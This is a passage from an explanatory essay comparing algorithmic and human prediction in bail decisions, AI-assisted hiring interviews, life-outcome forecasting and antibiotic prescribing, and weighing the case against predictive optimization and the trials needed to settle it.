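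Grove and Meehl's *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* reports the same pattern across 136 studies. In 2000, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, by Grove, Zald and colleagues, reported that formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas were substantially better in 33% to 47% of studies and experts in 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two were about equal. Formulas kept their advantage over experienced experts, and the advantage was larger when the experts had interviewed the person.

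Meehl accepted that an expert should sometimes overrule a formula. If a formula gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight, someone who knows the professor has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction. But experts tend to see such exceptions more often than they occur.

A simple model shows what an expert needs in order to win. Suppose a formula's predictions have a correlation of 0.5 with ability, so they explain 25% of the differences between applicants. A recruiter weighs the same facts equally well on average, but her ratings also vary with her mood and with whom she saw last. Let n be the variance of this noise, on a scale where ability has a variance of 1, and let s be the share of the differences in ability that only her private knowledge explains. If she uses that knowledge correctly, the correlation between her ratings and ability is

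(0.25 + s) / √(0.25 + s + n)

If n is 0.125 and the assessor has no private knowledge, her correlation is 0.41. To match the formula, she would need private knowledge that explains a further 9% of the differences in ability.

### Bail decisions in New York

American judges decide soon after an arrest whether a defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. In the best-known study of these decisions, *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg and colleagues trained a model on several years of New York City cases to predict the risk that a defendant would miss court. State law at the time allowed judges to consider only that risk. The researchers estimated that jailing the defendants with the highest predicted risk could cut missed appearances by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut the number of people jailed by up to 41.9% without increasing missed appearances.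 Judges had released nearly half of the 1% of defendants with the highest predicted risk, and more than half of those released missed court.

Nobody knows whether the jailed defendants would have appeared in court. For the headline estimates, the researchers assumed that these defendants would have behaved like released defendants with similar records, then checked how much worse their behavior would have to be to overturn the result. They also made a comparison that avoids this assumption, like the one between the bank's strict and lenient loan officers. Starting with the defendants whom the most lenient judges had released, they let the model choose additional people to jail. The model achieved the same improvement as somewhat stricter judges but jailed only about half as many additional people as those judges did.

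This comparison works because the court assigned cases to judges almost at random. But the study's framework also assumes that judges are equally good at predicting risk and differ only in leniency, as *Machine Predictions and Human Decisions with Variation in Payoffs and Skill* (Ribers and Ullrich, 2020) points out. The study of radiologists described earlier found that this kind of assumption can be badly wrong.

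Judges may also have aims that the model leaves out. A judge might release a risky defendant who is the only carer for a small child, or jail a less risky one for fear of violence. Kleinberg and colleagues tested some of these possibilities. Their rule also reduced rearrests, including those for violent crimes, and most of the gain remained when they kept the racial make-up of the jailed group the same. They couldn't test aims that weren't recorded, such as keeping a family together. The results come from simulations, so they show how much room for improvement there was, not what would happen if real judges received the predictions.

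### Job interviews by a voice AI

Field experiments can follow people after a real decision. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) studied applicants for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. A recruitment firm randomly assigned 67,056 eligible applications to an interview with a human recruiter, one with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. The agent followed the same interview guide as the recruiters and told applicants at the start that it was an AI. Applicants then took a language and reasoning test. In every group, a human recruiter reviewed the interview and the test and decided whether to make an offer.

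| Outcome | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% |
| Still employed a month later | 4.62% | 5.42% |
| Still employed a month later, among those who started | 82% | 82% |

Offers therefore rose by 12%, job starts by 18% and one-month retention by 17%. Only 13% of the firm's recruiters had expected the AI to improve retention, and 48% had expected it to reduce it. The last row of the table shows that retention rose because more people received offers and more of those who accepted turned up, while those who started were no more likely to last a month. A month is a short test in an industry where, by American estimates, up to 60% of workers leave each year. In a later version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) add that the people hired after AI interviews were no less productive.

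The AI in this experiment collected information about people but didn't score them. It covered a median of nine topics per interview, compared with five for recruiters, who ended many more interviews early because an applicant didn't meet a requirement. Jabarian and Henkel argue that many recruiters doing the same task differently add noise, which a consistent interviewer reduces. This is close to Meehl's explanation for the success of formulas. But recruiters knew which interviews the AI had conducted. They rated those interviews more highly, but in their decisions they gave the ratings less weight and the language test more, so part of the effect may come from how they used the test.

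About 5% of applicants refused to continue with the AI, and 7% of its interviews failed for technical reasons, although newer systems may do better. eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that recruiters also took about twice as long to review its interviews. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment, cautions that the study covers only one provider, one labour market and one type of job. Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at the firm after the study ended.

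### Later hiring trials

*Better Together* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a report from an AI interview helps recruiters choose applicants. In the first experiment, 1,108 applicants for technical jobs completed the interview. Some recruiters saw the report and the résumé, while others saw only the résumé and an automated score based on it. A hiring manager then interviewed everyone the recruiters shortlisted, without knowing which recruiters had seen the reports. The manager passed 46% of the people chosen with the report and 29% of those chosen without it. The sample was small, and the difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 34 percentage points. A second experiment in a live hiring process found a similar difference, but its margin of error included zero.

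Part of the benefit seems to come from checking applicants' claims about their skills. In the second experiment, about 21% of those who completed the interview had listed a required skill in which the AI found no sign of proficiency. An independent expert agreed with the AI on 96% of such classifications in a sample of recordings. However, the main outcome was based on another human interview, and the study has no data on job performance. Two of its four authors are affiliated with the company that makes the tool.

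*A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) compared human and automated scoring more directly. Professional recruiters and a commercial AI tool scored the same 1,019 recorded interviews for American technology jobs, and the researchers looked up the applicants' careers on LinkedIn a year later. The AI's scores generally predicted who had a job and how senior it was at least twice as well as the recruiters' scores did. Recruiters' scores varied with the time of day, and a strong or weak first answer influenced their ratings of later ones. The AI's shortlists also included more women and more applicants from underrepresented racial minorities.

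Getting a later job depends on another employer's decision, so it doesn't directly measure how good someone is at the work. Most of the largest American companies use this same tool, so some applicants may have been hired because other employers' software also gave them high scores. That would make the AI look more accurate than it is.

The two trials also found that many applicants don't finish automated interviews. In Aka and colleagues' experiments, about 75% of those invited didn't complete one. In the trial by Avery and colleagues, asking for a recorded interview with no live interviewer cut the share of applicants who continued by 45 percentage points, compared with 17 for a live online interview, and deterred some of the most qualified. Suppose an employer has 50 jobs and 2,000 applicants, and its recruiters' ratings have a correlation of 0.40 with ability. If three-quarters of applicants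 drop out at random, an automated interview would need a correlation of 0.53 to select people from the remaining 500 who are as able, on average, as those the recruiters would choose from all 2,000. If the best applicants are more likely to drop out, the correlation would need to be higher.

### How far anyone can predict a life

A method can beat human judgement and still predict badly. In the Fragile Families Challenge, which Matthew Salganik and colleagues published in 2020, 160 research teams tried to predict six outcomes for American families when the child was 15: the child's school grades and perseverance, the household's material hardship, and whether the family had faced eviction or the main carer had lost a job or taken job training. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) describes the data, which cover more than 4,000 families from the child's birth. Teams could use thousands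 of facts recorded up to age nine.

The organisers scored predictions on families whose outcomes the teams hadn't seen, using

R² = 1 − (squared error of the predictions / squared error of predicting the average)

A perfect model scores 1, and one that predicts the average for everybody scores 0. The best entries scored about 0.2 for hardship and grades and about 0.05 for the other outcomes. They barely beat a simple regression with four inputs, three about the mother and one about the child or family at age nine.

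Predictions with R² values this low can still be useful for selection. For well-calibrated predictions, an R² of 0.2 corresponds to a correlation of 0.45, about the same as the revised estimate for structured interviews. Even an R² of 0.05 corresponds to 0.22, the recent estimate for cognitive tests. An employer with many applicants can gain from such a score, but a social worker deciding about a single family learns much less from it. The yes-or-no outcomes are also hard to compare with one another, as *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* notes, because only 6% of families had faced eviction, while 23% of carers had taken job training.

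To find out why the predictions were so poor, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 of the families. Lundberg and colleagues also use a standard division of prediction error. For people with the same recorded features, it is

average squared error = variance of their outcomes + (average outcome − prediction)²

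Suppose landlords evict six of 100 families with identical records, and a model gives each family a 10% risk. The model's mean squared error has two parts: 0.0564 from the differing outcomes of families with the same record, and 0.0016 from predicting 10% when the actual rate is 6%. A better model using the same records could remove only the second part, which is less than 3% of the total. Reducing the first part requires recording something that distinguishes the six families, and the decisive event, such as an illness or a separation, may not have happened yet.

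*Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds* (2026) extends the result to hundreds of life outcomes and again finds little advantage over a simple procedure. Different data can help with some outcomes. *Large language models predict cognition and education close to or better than genomics or expert assessment* bases its finding on essays that British people born in 1958 wrote as children. An essay shows a child's use of language directly, but it is unlikely to contain much about a future eviction. The Fragile Families Challenge compared models with one another, not with people, so it doesn't show that a social worker would have done any better.

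### What doctors know and the model doesn't

Medicine is a good setting for testing private knowledge, because doctors examine their patients. Ribers and Ullrich studied Danish patients with suspected urinary tract infections. Doctors must decide whether to prescribe antibiotics to these patients several days before the laboratory reports whether bacteria are present. The result arrives whatever the doctor decides, so the study largely avoids the missing outcomes that complicate research on bail. However, it covers only patients whose samples went to a laboratory.

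The model used records of patients' age, work, income, past prescriptions and hospital visits. Doctors could also ask about symptoms and run quick tests in the clinic. On average, they relied more on this clinical information than on what they could have learned from the records, and more than a third of clinics seemed not to use the records' information at all. The researchers simulated three policies.

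| Policy | All prescriptions | Unnecessary prescriptions | Bacterial infections treated at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors see the model's prediction | −25.4% | −44.4% | −13.2% |
| Doctors give antibiotic resistance more weight | −25.4% | −33.4% | −20.0% |
| Model moves prescriptions from low-risk to high-risk patients | −10.0% | −25.2% | No change |

Combining the prediction with the doctor's knowledge reduced prescribing most efficiently, since pressuring doctors to prescribe less made them miss many more infections for the same reduction. But the 25.4% and the 10.0% aren't directly comparable, because the third policy leaves the number of treated infections unchanged, while showing doctors the prediction initially leaves about one infection untreated for every two unnecessary prescriptions avoided. Ribers and Ullrich find that the combination is best if society gives resistance at least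 as much weight as the average doctor does. They assume that doctors use the prediction sensibly, which may not happen in practice.

### The case against predictive optimization

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, argue that a class of scores should count as illegitimate until their developers show otherwise. The class consists of systems that use machine learning to predict a future outcome for an individual, when someone uses that prediction to make a decision about the person. A model that copies past essay marks doesn't qualify, because it doesn't predict a future event. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues collected 47 possible examples from 387 reports, articles and web pages, and examined eight with serious consequences.

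| System | Target | What the model predicts | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Risk before trial | Rearrest or missed court date | Release or bail |
| Allegheny Family Screening Tool | Child maltreatment | Foster care or repeated referrals | Whether to investigate a family |
| HireVue | Job performance | Success after joining a firm | Interview or hire |
| Navigate | Dropping out | Varies, such as graduation within four years | Extra help for students |
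| Upstart | Creditworthiness | Repayment or future salary | Loan and interest rate |
| Facebook's suicide prediction | Suicide risk | Whether an assessor would see high risk | Welfare check |
| ImpactPro | Medical need | Healthcare costs | Extra care |
| Velogica | Life insurance risk | Death or a lapsed policy | Policy and price |

They list seven recurring shortcomings. Earlier sections covered three: the label may not match the target, outcomes may be hard to predict, and people may game the score. A fourth is that the people in the training data may differ from those the system later scores. The Public Safety Assessment, another American bail tool, was built on data from 1.5 million cases, yet in some places that use it, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in those data.

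A fifth problem is that a good prediction may not lead to a good decision. One student may be likely to leave college because she is moving to another city, and another because he is failing his courses. Both have a high predicted risk, but tutoring can help only the second student.

A risk label can predict rearrest equally well in two groups and still wrongly mark more people in one of them as high-risk. Suppose police rearrest 60% of people with a high-risk label and 20% of those with a low-risk label, whichever group they belong to. If half of group A and a quarter of group B get the high-risk label, then among people who are not rearrested, 33% of group A and 14% of group B were labelled high-risk. When groups have different overall rearrest rates, no adjustment can equalise these errors while keeping each label's rearrest rate the same in both groups, unless prediction is perfect. This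 is why ProPublica and the defenders of COMPAS could both cite accurate figures.

People need a workable way to challenge an automated system's mistakes, and providing one costs much of the money that automation was supposed to save. In the Netherlands, a system for detecting welfare fraud wrongly accused about 30,000 parents, and the government resigned over the scandal.

Wang and colleagues say that all seven shortcomings apply to all eight systems, but by their own ratings the evidence is only partial or circumstantial in 34 of the 56 combinations. They attribute many of these gaps to corporate secrecy and a lack of research. They also say that technical changes can't easily remove the shortcomings. This claim is too strong for some shortcomings, since changing the label that Optum's health score was trained to predict removed most of its measured racial gap. The claim is more persuasive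 for differences between groups and for appeals, where better engineering wouldn't solve the problem.

One alternative they suggest is a partial lottery among everyone who meets a minimum standard. This lowers the average ability of the people selected, and lowers it more when the score is a good measure of ability. If the employer with 2,000 applicants draws its 50 recruits at random from the top 500 instead of hiring the top 50, their average ability falls from 1.17 to 0.64 standard deviations above the mean when the score's correlation with ability is 0.5. When the correlation is 0.22, it falls only from 0.51 to 0.28, so a lottery is a reasonable replacement for a weak score.

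### Evidence that would settle the dispute

Defenders of automated scores argue that a flaw in a score isn't a reason to abandon it if people make the same mistake more often. Recruiters and judges also have to predict the future from incomplete records, and applicants can flatter an interviewer just as they can stuff a résumé with keywords. In a paper on criminal justice, Mullainathan, who co-wrote the bail study, and a co-author describe a human system that treats similar defendants differently and makes predictable mistakes. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024) estimate in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Algorithms* that algorithms in regulation, justice, medicine and education could produce benefits while saving governments money. They take this as a reason to develop and test such systems, but not necessarily to use them everywhere at once.

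The reply is sound but limited. Wang and colleagues accept that human judgement is noisy, costly and biased, and that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative is worse. But one comparison in which an automated score beats people doesn't justify every product. Wang and colleagues cite research in which COMPAS predicted reoffending no better than people with little or no expertise in criminal justice, and a model with two inputs did about as well as COMPAS with 137. Sellers' own figures aren't sufficient evidence either. The health software company Epic reported that its sepsis warning tool would rank a patient who developed sepsis above one who didn't 76% to 83% of the time, but outside researchers put the figure at 63%.

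A fair trial of a score would randomly assign cases to human judgement alone, the score alone, or a person who sees the score. It has to measure final decisions, because people often ignore recommendations. Aka and colleagues cite a study in which managers who overruled a job test hired people who left sooner than those the test would have chosen. The outcome should be close to what the score is meant to measure, and whoever records it shouldn't know how the person was chosen. A trial of bail decisions would need to record harm to defendants' jobs and families as well as missed court dates, or it would repeat the weakness of the simulations. Any trial should also count the people who drop out, and last long enough for applicants to learn how to game the score.

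Few organisations could run such a trial alone. Suppose one method's scores have a correlation of 0.5 with ability and another's have a correlation of 0.4, and each method selects the top 2.5% of its applicants. The first method's recruits would be more able by about 0.23 standard deviations on average. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need well over 200 recruits from each method, even with a perfect measure of ability. The employer with 50 jobs would have to pool its results with other firms or wait for years.

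Without such evidence, people disagree about who should have to prove what. Wang and colleagues want developers to provide the proof, and to provide more of it when a decision is severe, imposes a burden rather than offering an opportunity, or leaves people no other institution to turn to. The case for requiring more proof is therefore stronger for bail than for customer service jobs, where a rejected applicant can try another firm. The same reasons apply to a judge who decides without a score, so a court that demands proof from the developer should also collect evidence on its judges.
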